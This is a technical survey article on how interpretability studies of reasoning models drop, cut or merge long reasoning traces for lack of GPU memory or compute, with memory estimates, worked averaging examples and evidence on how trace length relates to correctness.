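# How dropping long reasoning traces for lack of memory biases interpretability findings

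## Reasoning traces and the methods used to study them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. This work is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the earlier tokens as input for each new one.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation. In reasoning models, they look for the point in a trace where the answer becomes fixed, the components that carry information from one step to the next, and the steps the answer depends on. These analyses take more compute and memory as traces grow longer, so studies often leave out traces that are too long to generate in full or to fit in GPU memory. Findings about the remaining traces may not hold for the ones left out.

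### How long traces run

The length of a reasoning trace varies greatly with the problem. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 16 traces per question from each of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The traces averaged 3,678 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 13,121 on the AIME, a harder competition for US school students. Length also varied widely between models on the same questions. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1,400 tokens on MATH500 and 8,210 on the AIME, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking averaged 4,716 and 15,649. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, found a similar spread within competition mathematics, where Qwen3-32B averaged 6,130 tokens on the AMC 2023 and 15,606 on the AIME 2025. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026)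 reports large differences for a small model too, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that averaged 2,700 tokens on grade-school word problems and 17,500 on the AIME.

Larger models on harder material go well beyond this. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, gave models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest level and the hardest, the mean output rose from 7,700 to 36,800 tokens for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 10,600 to 61,300 for Kimi K2, and neither model solved more than 1% of the hardest puzzles. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, asked models to prove that two programs compute the same number sequence, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Median output was 60,800 tokens for MiniMax-M3, 78,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 114,000 for GLM-5.2. (Both studies count the final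 answer along with the trace.)

Harder problems do not always produce longer traces, however. On the research-level mathematics problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 62,800 output tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest. The drop was steeper among failed attempts, from 79,100 to 54,800, perhaps because the model abandons each approach sooner when the problem is very hard. Users can also change the length. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have three settings for reasoning effort, named Non-Think, High and Max. Trace lengths are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the settings.

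### Why studies cap generation

A token cap is the largest number of tokens that a study allows a model to generate or an analysis to process. Model providers set some caps. *Lost in Context* (2026) used the highest output limit that each provider's public interface offered, which was 60,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking and 128,000 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Other caps keep the amount of compute manageable. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates the chance of success at points along a trace by generating many continuations. It capped each continuation at 4,096 tokens on AIME problems because longer ones would have made the sampling infeasible. For scoring final answers alone, the study allowed 32,768 tokens, eight times as many.

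Even a high token limit can cut off a large share of traces. Lin and Chen used a limit of 131,072 tokens. Out of 200 attempts per model, it cut off 19 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 by MiniMax-M3 and 71 by GLM-5.2. It cut off none on the 21 tasks that a single line of automated proof could settle.

Studies can still include traces that reach the length cap before finishing. Luo and Chen score such a run as a wrong answer, and *Beyond the Opening* (2026), a study of how a trace's first token affects its length, includes unfinished traces in its statistics at the length they had reached. GPU memory also limits analyses of a model's internals, and can exclude even a trace that finished normally.

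### What goes into each method and what comes out

The model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at a single position. The lists of numbers these parts produce are called activations. Most of the findings discussed later come from six methods.

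**Probes on activations.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of interest from a model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1's traces for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The probes used activations from the trace up to a given point to estimate the probability that the model would eventually choose each of the four options. The best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. An ordinary linear probe, which uses only one token's activations, reached 32%, not far above chance. The training label is the model's final answer, so a trace that hit the cap before answering has no label.

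In **forced answering**, the researcher stops a trace at some point and makes the model answer immediately. The input is the partial trace followed by short text that opens an answer, and the output is a distribution over answers. Boppana and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to the four option letters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 answers at every sentence, and Guan and colleagues sampled 16 at intervals of roughly 256 tokens. The method needs no access to activations. Its weakness is that forced answers can stay wrong until a decisive step late in the trace, even when earlier sentences had already made the model likely to reach that step.

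**Activation patching** measures how one component of the model, such as an attention head, affects its next-token probabilities. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, for example a problem and the same problem with one number changed, then runs the second again while replacing the head's activations with those stored from the first. If the probabilities move towards the first problem's answer, the head carries information on which the answer depends. The two inputs normally have to correspond position by position, which is easy to arrange for short prompts but difficult for two long traces that follow different steps.

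**Attention suppression between sentences.** Bogdan and colleagues took a finished trace, blocked all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and ran the model over the same text again. They then compared the next-token probabilities at each later position with those of the normal run, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Averaging the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens of a later sentence gives one number for how strongly that sentence depends on the blocked one. A whole trace produces a table with an entry for every pair of sentences, so the table grows with the square of the trace's length. A trace of 144 sentences, the average in their data, has about 10,300 pairs. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a similar method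 but delete the passage and measure how much less probable the later text becomes.

A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward block. Researchers train it to reproduce the block's output while using only a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced every feed-forward block of a model with a transcoder. For each reasoning step, their method produces an attribution graph whose nodes are the input tokens, active features and predicted tokens, and whose weighted links show how strongly each node influenced the next. They also corrected some of the model's errors by altering individual features, a technique closely related to activation patching. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because the searching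 and backtracking of reasoning models can obscure the computation in a single step. They describe the method as too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier. Their experiments did not include the long traces at issue here.

**Resampling** gives the model a trace up to a chosen sentence and has it write the rest many times, producing a distribution of final answers. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations at each sentence and compared those that began with the original sentence to those that began with a sentence of different meaning. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits a base-16 number has. It was heading for the wrong answer until the thirteenth sentence, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of correct continuations then rose sharply. Forced answering at the same point did not reveal the change. At 100 continuations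 per sentence, studying a single trace of 144 sentences requires 14,400 partial traces. Boppana and colleagues note that this can be impractical for very large models or very long traces.

### Which traces a claim counts

Some of these methods can explain a single trace, and Wei and colleagues limit themselves to that. But most published claims are about a model, and these are usually based on averages over traces. Bogdan and colleagues scored each attention head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by how much it concentrates on a few earlier sentences. They scored each trace separately, then averaged the scores over 20 traces from ten problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. Those traces had a mean length of 4,208 tokens, whereas Guan and colleagues measured a mean of 11,849 tokens for the same model on the AIME.

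Whether that gap matters depends on the target population, which is the full set of traces a study is meant to draw a conclusion about. The 20 traces may represent those on moderately hard problems of this kind fairly well. But they provide little evidence about traces on competition problems, which are also part of the population if the study is about the model's mathematical reasoning in general. A usable definition of the population has to include the model, the questions, the sampling settings and the reasoning effort.

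The result also depends on how the average weights the traces. Suppose that trace $s$ on question $q$ has length $L_{qs}$, that $x_{qs}$ is the quantity of interest, such as the fraction of the trace that comes after the model has settled on its answer, and that $n_q$ is the number of traces for question $q$, out of $Q$ questions. Three averages are in use:

$$\text{per question: } \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_s x_{qs} \qquad \text{per trace: } \frac{\sum_q\sum_s x_{qs}}{\sum_q n_q} \qquad \text{per token: } \frac{\sum_q\sum_s L_{qs}\,x_{qs}}{\sum_q\sum_s L_{qs}}$$

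The per-question average gives every question the same weight, however many traces it has. In the per-trace average, a question with more traces counts for more, and in the per-token average, a trace of 20,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 2,000. In an invented example, an easy question has four traces of 2,000 tokens, each with 80% of its length after the settling point, and a hard question has four traces of 20,000 tokens, each with 20%. The per-question and per-trace averages are both 50%, but the per-token average is about 25%.

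| Traces in the analysis | Per question | Per trace | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Three of the four hard ones left out | 50% | 68% | 37% |
| All four hard ones left out | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The per-question average still works when three of a question's four traces are dropped, because the remaining trace represents them, but it fails when all four are dropped. Real traces are less interchangeable. Guan and colleagues measured the share of each trace that comes after forced answers first reach their highest accuracy. This share differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question.

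Published figures use different weightings and often different definitions. Guan and colleagues report that 64.3% of a trace comes after the point of highest accuracy, averaging first within questions, then over questions, benchmarks and models. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after the model has reached its final answer. The first figure is an average over traces and the second is a share of tokens. They measure different quantities, and leaving out long traces could affect them differently.

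When a study leaves out long traces for lack of compute, its findings may not hold for the whole target population. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports AIME accuracies for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that cover only outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The three such models that Guan and colleagues tested averaged between 11,000 and 13,000 tokens on AIME questions, so the reported accuracies probably describe a small and unusual minority of the traces. Milder omissions also change the results. In Lin and Chen's experiment, GLM-5.2's median output was 114,000 tokens over all 200 attempts, but 87,800 over those that ended before the cap. Leaving out long traces makes outputs look shorter than they are. The direction of the error in a probe's accuracy or an attention head's score depends on how that quantity changes with trace length.

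## Where memory runs out and what studies do about it

The number of long traces a study drops depends largely on what its method has to hold in GPU memory. Some of this data grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the trace, $n$, and some grows with $n^2$. A trace eight times as long needs eight times the memory in the first case and 64 times in the second.

### What an analysis keeps in memory

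Qwen3-8B, one of the four models that Wei and colleagues studied, has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. A large research GPU typically has 80 GB of memory, and the model's weights take up about 16 GB however long the trace is.

**The key-value cache.** For every token, each layer computes keys, which determine how much attention later tokens give to it, and values, which carry the information they receive. The model saves both to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In Qwen3-8B, groups of four attention heads share keys and values, so each of the 36 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes $2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2$ bytes, or about 147 KB, per token. At 16,384 tokens, it takes 2.4 GB.

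**Saved activations.** A probe needs the activations at each position it examines. In a 36-layer model, saving one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer and token takes 4.8 GB at 16,384 tokens, and a probe that reads only one layer needs a thirty-sixth of that. Researchers can also move saved activations to ordinary memory or disk, so they seldom have to drop a trace because of the space activations take up.

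**Next-token distributions.** Comparing two runs by Kullback–Leibler divergence requires a probability for each of roughly 152,000 vocabulary entries at every position, which takes 5 GB per run at 16,384 tokens. AttriCoT, the attribution method of Wei and colleagues, needs far less memory because it uses only the probability of each token that appears in the trace.

**Gradients.** Gradient methods work backwards from an output to find how strongly each earlier activation affected it, so the software has to keep many intermediate results from the forward pass. For this model, that is roughly 50,000 numbers per layer and token, or about 60 GB at 16,384 tokens. The software can discard some of these results and recompute them when needed, but the run then takes longer.

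**Attention weights.** To process one token, an attention head compares it with the tokens up to that point and gives each a weight. For a whole trace the weights form a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, called an attention map. (Half the table is empty, since a token cannot attend to later ones, but standard software stores the full square.) With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $b$ bytes per number, all the maps together take

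$$M = L \times H \times n^2 \times b$$

bytes. For Qwen3-8B this is $36 \times 32 \times 2{,}000^2 \times 2$, or about 9 GB, at 2,000 tokens. At 16,384 tokens it is about 618 GB, which would fill nearly eight 80 GB GPUs.

| Held in memory (Qwen3-8B) | Grows with | 2,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | fixed | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Key-value cache | $n$ | 0.3 GB | 2.4 GB |
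| One activation vector per layer and token | $n$ | 0.6 GB | 4.8 GB |
| Next-token distributions, one run | $n$ | 0.6 GB | 5.0 GB |
| Intermediate results for gradients (rough) | $n$ | 7 GB | 60 GB |
| All attention maps | $n^2$ | 9.2 GB | 618 GB |

Ordinary inference doesn't store these maps. Memory-saving attention code such as FlashAttention computes each map in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the head's output and then discards the block. Memory use grows quadratically with sequence length only when researchers need the weights themselves, for example to score each head by how it distributes its attention. A GPU that generated a trace can therefore run out of memory when a researcher analyses the same trace.

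The problem is milder when a method has to change the attention weights and the memory-saving code does not allow it. The usual fallback builds the attention maps one layer at a time, which takes about 17 GB of memory at 16,384 tokens even if the analysis saves none of them.

If all the maps have to stay on one 80 GB GPU alongside the weights, the limit for Qwen3-8B is about 5,300 tokens. In Guan and colleagues' data, the average MATH500 trace would fit, but the average AIME trace was more than twice the limit.

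### Node limits in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which link the active features of a model's transcoders, reach the memory limit much sooner. In the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, up to 128 features can be active in each of 32 layers for each token, or up to 4,096 features per token. A text of only 100 tokens can therefore have up to about 410,000 active features, and a full table of the links between them would take about 336 GB at 2 bytes per link.

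For this reason, studies limit the number of features in the graph. Zhao and colleagues allow at most 4,096 feature nodes. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to code written by Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, and builds a graph for each line. It allows 8,192 feature nodes, to limit the graph's size and memory use.

A fixed limit covers a smaller share of the features as the text gets longer. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, the graph could hold every active feature for a text of one token, but as little as 1% of them at 100 tokens and 0.1% at 1,000. The share also falls over a single trace, because the graph for each step includes the text before it. The software selects features by their influence on the model's output, so the graph loses a smaller share of the important computation than of the features, though that loss probably still grows with length.

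The limit could also distort measurements taken from the graph. Besides features, a graph contains an error node for every layer and position, representing the part of the feed-forward block's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The limit does not apply to these nodes. He and colleagues divide the total influence of the error nodes by that of the features, and treat a high ratio as a sign of fragile logic. A longer text has more error nodes but still no more than 8,192 features, so the ratio may rise simply because the text is longer.

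Zhao and colleagues also give their classifier the total number of active features. The transcoders allow a fixed number of active features per token, so this total is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The classifier can therefore use text length as evidence of an error, even though length is not a listed input.

Even with such measures, the method can need more memory than a large GPU has. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied Zhao and colleagues' method to traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four question sets. On a single 80 GB GPU, it ran out of memory on two of them, one on logic and one on difficult biology. Reasoning models usually write much longer traces than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

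### When time runs out first

Some analyses fit in memory but take too long. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) points out that forcing an answer at every sentence takes up to one model run per sentence, plus one with no reasoning. If each run starts from the beginning, the computation grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more stopping points and, on average, more text before each. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average in the data of Bogdan and colleagues, the runs would process about 305,000 tokens in total, and for a trace four times as long, about 4.9 million. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by reusing the key-value cache for the text that successive runs share.

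Reuse is less helpful when a method changes the text in the middle, because every later key and value changes too. AttriCoT divides the question and the model's output into units, usually sentences or lines of the question and paragraphs of the output. It deletes each unit in turn, runs the model again and uses a linear regression to turn the changes in probability into a score for each pair of units. Its main computational advantage is that the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. But a longer text also makes each run longer, so the total computation still grows roughly with the square of the length.

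Checking the scores takes far more model runs than computing them. For each unit of output, Wei and colleagues delete the highest-scoring earlier unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of all earlier units, running the model each time. A question of ten units with an output of 100 units requires 110 runs to compute the scores and about 1,200 to check them. With 400 units of output, the check would take about 16,800 runs, each over a longer text. This is why the study limits the number of steps per trace.

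Activation patching can be slow even on very small models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) compared a model's runs with and without written reasoning. They took the output of one attention head at one reasoning token, inserted it into the run without reasoning just before the answer, and measured the effect on the model's prediction. They repeated this for every head and token. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, a single token took about 29.6 seconds on one GPU.

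The time grows only linearly with trace length, because the run that receives the activations is always short. At the same speed, a 100-token trace would take 49 minutes and a 4,208-token trace about 35 hours.

### How six studies handle long traces

Studies respond to these limits in five main ways. They drop the trace, drop the whole question, cut the trace short, merge its steps, or choose tasks that produce only short traces. Several studies combine two of these methods.

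| Study | Limit | Rule | Number left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Token cap; 100 steps per trace | Drop a logic puzzle unless all four models finish; merge steps above 100 | About 56 of 620 puzzles; no figures for each model |
| He and colleagues | 550 characters of input; 8,192 feature nodes | Skip longer inputs | Not reported |
| Scalena and colleagues | 16,384 tokens; GPU memory | Drop traces that cause out-of-memory errors | Not given with the rule |
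| Shen and colleagues | 80 GB of GPU memory | Analyse only selected tokens in each sentence | No dataset; the earlier method failed on two of four |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4,096 feature nodes | Choose short tasks; cut each trace after its first error | Only the final number of steps |
| Dura and colleagues | Run time | Choose short word problems | Does not apply |

Six papers are too few to show how common each rule is, but they show that readers may learn little about the missing traces. Wei and colleagues' logic puzzles are the only case where a reader can work out how many questions a length limit removed. None of the six papers gives the lengths of the dropped traces where it states its rule.

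### Dropping the trace

The simplest rule is to leave out any trace that the analysis cannot process. When a study drops traces because of out-of-memory errors, as Scalena and colleagues did with some of theirs, the cutoff depends on the GPU, the batch size and what else is in the GPU's memory. Another team could follow the same written procedure on a larger GPU and end up with a different set of traces.

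Out-of-memory exclusion has one advantage over a token cap, which is that researchers already have the complete text of the dropped trace. They can report its length and whether its answer was correct with little extra work, whereas they know only that a capped trace would have been longer.

Before the analysis, He and colleagues drop any prompt longer than 550 characters to avoid very long contexts when building the graphs. Each graph covers one line of code in its context, so the limit presumably applies to the task description plus the code up to that line. If so, it mainly removes the later lines of longer programs.

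In the study, GPT-4o labeled each line of a program as correct or incorrect. It was instructed that once a line violates the task's requirements, all later lines count as incorrect too. Incorrect lines therefore tend to come late in a program, where the filter is most likely to remove them, so the remaining lines probably include too few incorrect ones.

The filter also makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. He and colleagues compared programs of 10, 20 and 30 lines, and their classifier did better on the longer ones. The chance that it ranked a random incorrect line as more suspect than a random correct one rose from about 80% to nearly 92%. But 30 lines fit within 550 characters only if they average about 18 characters each, even before counting the task description. If the filter applied to this comparison, the longer programs were either unusually compact or represented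 mostly by their early lines, so the result may not hold for longer code in general.

### Dropping the question

To compare several models on the same questions, researchers may drop a question for all of them if one model's trace is missing. Wei and colleagues did this with ZebraLogic, a set of about 3,200 logic-grid puzzles that tend to produce long traces. For lack of compute, they ran their four models on only the first 620 or so. A significant portion of the outputs reached the maximum length before the marker that ends the reasoning. The researchers kept only the 564 puzzles that all four models had finished.

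The rule removed about 56 puzzles (9%), along with all 224 traces that the four models wrote for them. At least one trace per puzzle, or 56 in total, must have been unfinished, but the models may have completed some or all of the other 168. Between 2% and 9% of the original 2,480 traces were therefore unfinished. A count of unfinished traces for each model would have given the exact figure.

The model that writes the longest traces has the most influence on which puzzles remain. In this study that was probably DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whose traces were generally the longest of the four. A model with shorter traces can lose complete traces because another model ran out of tokens on the same puzzle. Adding more models to the comparison tends to increase the loss. If each model finished 90% of its traces, independently of the others, all four would finish on only 66% of the puzzles. In practice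 the loss is smaller, because the same difficult puzzles tend to produce long traces in every model.

Wei and colleagues measured the size of each of the 564 remaining puzzles as its number of rows times its number of columns, and found sizes from 4 to 36. The models wrote more tokens and did worse on larger puzzles. The remaining set therefore still varies widely in difficulty, but these results don't show how it differs from the set before the exclusions. Since larger puzzles led to longer traces, the 56 dropped puzzles were probably larger on average. Comparing their sizes with those of the 564 kept puzzles would need no further computation, because a puzzle's size is known before any model attempts it.

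The same study also reduced MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, to 100 questions from each of 14 subjects, again to save compute. Random sampling makes the results less precise but does not favour short traces. The 56 missing puzzles are fewer than the questions left out of MMLU-Pro, but their absence is a more serious problem for any claim about how the models handle hard puzzles.

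### Cutting the trace

Cutting keeps the first part of a trace and discards the rest. A token cap does this automatically when a study includes unfinished traces, as *Beyond the Opening* does. The question stays in the data, but the analysis cannot include anything after the cut.

Zhao and colleagues cut their traces for a different reason. They wanted to label every reasoning step as correct or incorrect, but steps after a mistake are hard to label. In one of their examples, the model drops a pair of parentheses from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly, so its later steps are valid but apply to the wrong expression. Human annotators disagreed mostly about steps like these, so the study discards everything after the first incorrect step in each trace. It therefore has no data on how the model continues after a mistake, or whether the model recovers.

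A second rule removed more of the errors. For the arithmetic and logic problems, the study kept a step only if two labelling methods agreed on it. According to the study, this was more likely to remove ambiguous incorrect steps. The published figures suggest that the effect was large. The study generated 10,000 arithmetic expressions at each of four sizes, and the model's accuracy fell from 95% with three operators to 53% with ten. That implies about 9,250 wrong final answers, about half of them on the largest expressions. The final arithmetic dataset contains only about 1,900 incorrect steps. Each trace can contribute at most one, so most of the failed attempts appear to have no labelled error in the data.

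### Merging steps and selecting tokens

Studies can also keep the whole trace but analyse it in less detail. AttriCoT splits a trace into steps at blank lines. If there are more than 100, it merges neighbouring steps into exactly 100 groups, keeping their lengths as even as possible. A trace with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, while one with 1,000 steps becomes 100 blocks of ten.

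Merging paragraphs into blocks keeps difficult questions in the data and limits the number of runs, but it makes units larger in long traces than in short ones. Deleting ten paragraphs removes more information than deleting one, so the scores for merged and unmerged traces are not directly comparable. Distances also change, because neighbouring units may start one paragraph apart in a short trace but ten apart in a long one. Links between paragraphs in the same block disappear from the results. A finding that influence fades after a certain number of steps could therefore depend partly on how many traces needed merging.

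Shen and colleagues reduce the detail by analyzing only selected tokens. In each sentence, they first exclude the tokens the model was most certain about. They then replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. They combine the two changes into a score and include only the highest-scoring tokens in the sentence's attribution graph. This cut the number of tokens analyzed by 62–69% and peak memory by 48–55%, and the method ran on all four datasets.

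This approach gives a narrower view of the computation. Each graph takes the question and a single sentence as its input, so it cannot show how the model used an earlier sentence. The selection also assumes that tokens with little effect on the text matter little to the model's internal computation. The results offer some support for this assumption. On the two datasets where the earlier method ran, the new one detected unfaithful reasoning more accurately (78% against 68%, and 77% against 63%). But the two methods also differ in other ways, and there is no comparison on the datasets where memory ran out.

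### Choosing short tasks

A study can also avoid the problem by choosing questions and models that produce short traces. Dura and colleagues used 32 simple arithmetic word problems and a small model that writes out its reasoning only when the prompt shows it how. Zhao and colleagues used grade-school word problems and arithmetic and logical expressions, and also avoided reasoning models.

Both studies are open about this choice. Dura and colleagues state that their findings may not extend to larger models or to specialised reasoning models. Short tasks may be best for studying how a model carries out a single step of arithmetic. But citing the result as evidence about long reasoning traces is a problem, because those traces may involve searching, backtracking and checking that never occur in a short solution.

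Of the five rules, using only short tasks leaves the least information for a later correction. A study that drops traces can still report how many it dropped and on which questions. With only short tasks, the long traces are never generated, so any estimate of how they would have differed has to come from other data.

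## How long traces differ from short ones

Traces run long for two reasons, and a length limit doesn't distinguish between them. Some questions take more work, so attempts at them tend to be long. Attempts at the same question also vary in length, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and may go straight to the answer in one attempt and take a detour in another.

Most comparisons of long and short traces mix these between-question and within-question differences. With $L_{qs}$ again the length of trace $s$ on question $q$, let $y_{qs}$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every question has the same number of traces, the covariance of length and correctness over all traces splits into two parts:

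$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(\bar L_q, \bar y_q)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Cov}_s(L_{qs}, y_{qs})\big]}_{\text{within questions}}$$

where $\bar L_q$ and $\bar y_q$ are the averages for one question. A negative total could mean that hard questions produce long traces, that detours lead to errors, or both.

A memory limit that removes every trace on a question drops that question from the analysis. If the limit removes only the longer attempts, the remaining ones may be correct more often than is typical for that question.

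### Limits that remove whole questions

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, twice on all 500 MATH500 problems with a cap of 512 tokens, changing only the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. About 45% of the traces, or roughly 225, hit the cap in each run, and 195 problems hit it in both. Two unrelated sets of that size would share only about 100 problems, so whether a trace hit the cap depended heavily on the problem.

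The contrast is sharper between question sets. In *DiffAdapt* (2025), Qwen3-4B's longest responses were about 1,500 tokens on grade-school word problems and 18,000 on the AIME 2024. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested the same model on four harder sets with a cap of 2,048 tokens. The model hit the cap in 93.3% of runs, and in nearly every run on AIME and AMC problems. A study that pooled all these questions and dropped unfinished traces would keep mostly grade-school word problems.

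In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) generated 100 traces with Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems, then dropped all traces above a given number of words. Lowering this limit at first removed only some of the attempts at a problem, but eventually removed entire problems.

| Word limit | Traces dropped | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
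| None | 0% | 73.2% | 64.5% |
| 12,000 | 34.3% | 80.6% | 71.7% |
| 10,000 | 44.3% | 82.9% | 68.0% |
| 8,000 | 55.7% | 71.9% | 54.4% |
| 5,000 | 78.3% | 45.7% | 35.9% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

Accuracy collapses at low limits even though the short traces in these data are mostly right. On the 2024 problems, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one 14,898. The collapse probably occurs because accuracy here is an average over questions, and any question with no traces left scores zero. At 2,000 words, the accuracies of 10.0% and 6.7% correspond to three and two questions out of 30. If so, moderate limits raised accuracy by removing the worse attempts, and the strictest limit left only about five of the 60 questions in the data.

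### Longer attempts at the same question

To isolate the within-question part, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models. They used 300 problems from US mathematics competitions, spread evenly over six difficulty levels, and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They subtracted the question's averages from each trace's length and correctness, then correlated what was left. A hard question with uniformly long traces therefore adds nothing to the correlation. They left out questions that a model always or never solved, because these carry no information about it either.

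On both sets, most of the models were right less often in their longer attempts. The pattern was most consistent on the three hardest levels of mathematics. On easier problems the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. The researchers sampled most models at four temperatures, so some of the variation between attempts may come from the temperature.

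Trace length may partly reflect failed attempts within the trace. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of reasoning steps and mark the steps in branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. The share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, and it did so for all ten models on both datasets.

They also tested whether failed branches cause errors. They took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted a failed branch and everything after it, and had the model continue from there. They compared these continuations with ones that kept the failed branch. Deleting the last failed branch raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Deleting a branch also shortens the text, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect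 of failure from that of length.

If a failed branch influences what the model does afterwards, some of the model's components presumably carry that influence. Short traces contain fewer failed branches, so a mechanistic study limited to short traces could easily miss those components or underestimate their importance.

### What lies beyond the cap

Longer traces are more often wrong, but the traces a cap removes can still be mostly right. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) generated 30 responses to every MATH500 problem with each of three models, under a cap of 65,536 tokens. For one of them, the reasoning model Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the median length was 1,833 tokens for correct responses and 9,924 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong response, the wrong one was longer 89% of the time.

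Yet only 580 of the model's 15,000 responses (4%) were wrong. By Chen's figures, a cap of 8,192 tokens would have cut off nearly 700 correct responses, which is more than the total number of wrong ones, so most of the lost responses would have been correct. At 16,384 tokens, the cap that Scalena and colleagues used, at most about half of the lost responses would have been correct. At 32,768 tokens, at least eleven responses would have been lost, only two of them correct. Whether a cap removes mostly correct or mostly wrong responses therefore depends on where it is set, as well as on the model and the questions.

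Many studies fall at the low end of this range. Cochran also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a sample of 50 MATH500 problems. It hit a cap of 600 tokens on 58% of them and one of 4,096 tokens on 22%. The lengths fell into two clusters, with 22 traces under 750 tokens and 11 beyond 4,000. By contrast, the chat model's share of unfinished traces on all 500 problems fell from 36.0% at 600 tokens to 0.4% at 4,096.

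Cochran describes the reasoning model as either solving a problem quickly or deliberating for longer than any tested cap allowed. The evidence for the second half is weak. In Guan and colleagues' data, models in this family averaged more than 11,000 tokens on the AIME, so many of the 11 traces may just have needed a higher cap. The sample is also small. For the chat model, the share at 600 tokens was 30% on 50 problems and 36% on the full set.

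Raising the token cap can recover many traces. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), successive increases cut the share of unfinished answers from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The study suggests that problem difficulty mattered at least as much as the cap. Even very long traces can be worth continuing. *GVS5H* (2026) raised the cap for Qwen3.8-27B on coding tasks from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, and the model's score rose by 3.2 points to 70.0%.

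A larger token budget helped much less in a study of counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, showed models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Above that capacity, reasoning ran to a median of about 2,100 tokens for correct answers, 2,700 for wrong numbers and 6,400 when the model returned no number. Nearly all the traces without a number ended at the cap, so their natural length is known only to exceed it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats such attempts, which are called right-censored, as a separate outcome. In the counting study, right and wrong answers differed little in length, and dropping capped traces would mainly remove attempts that produced no answer.

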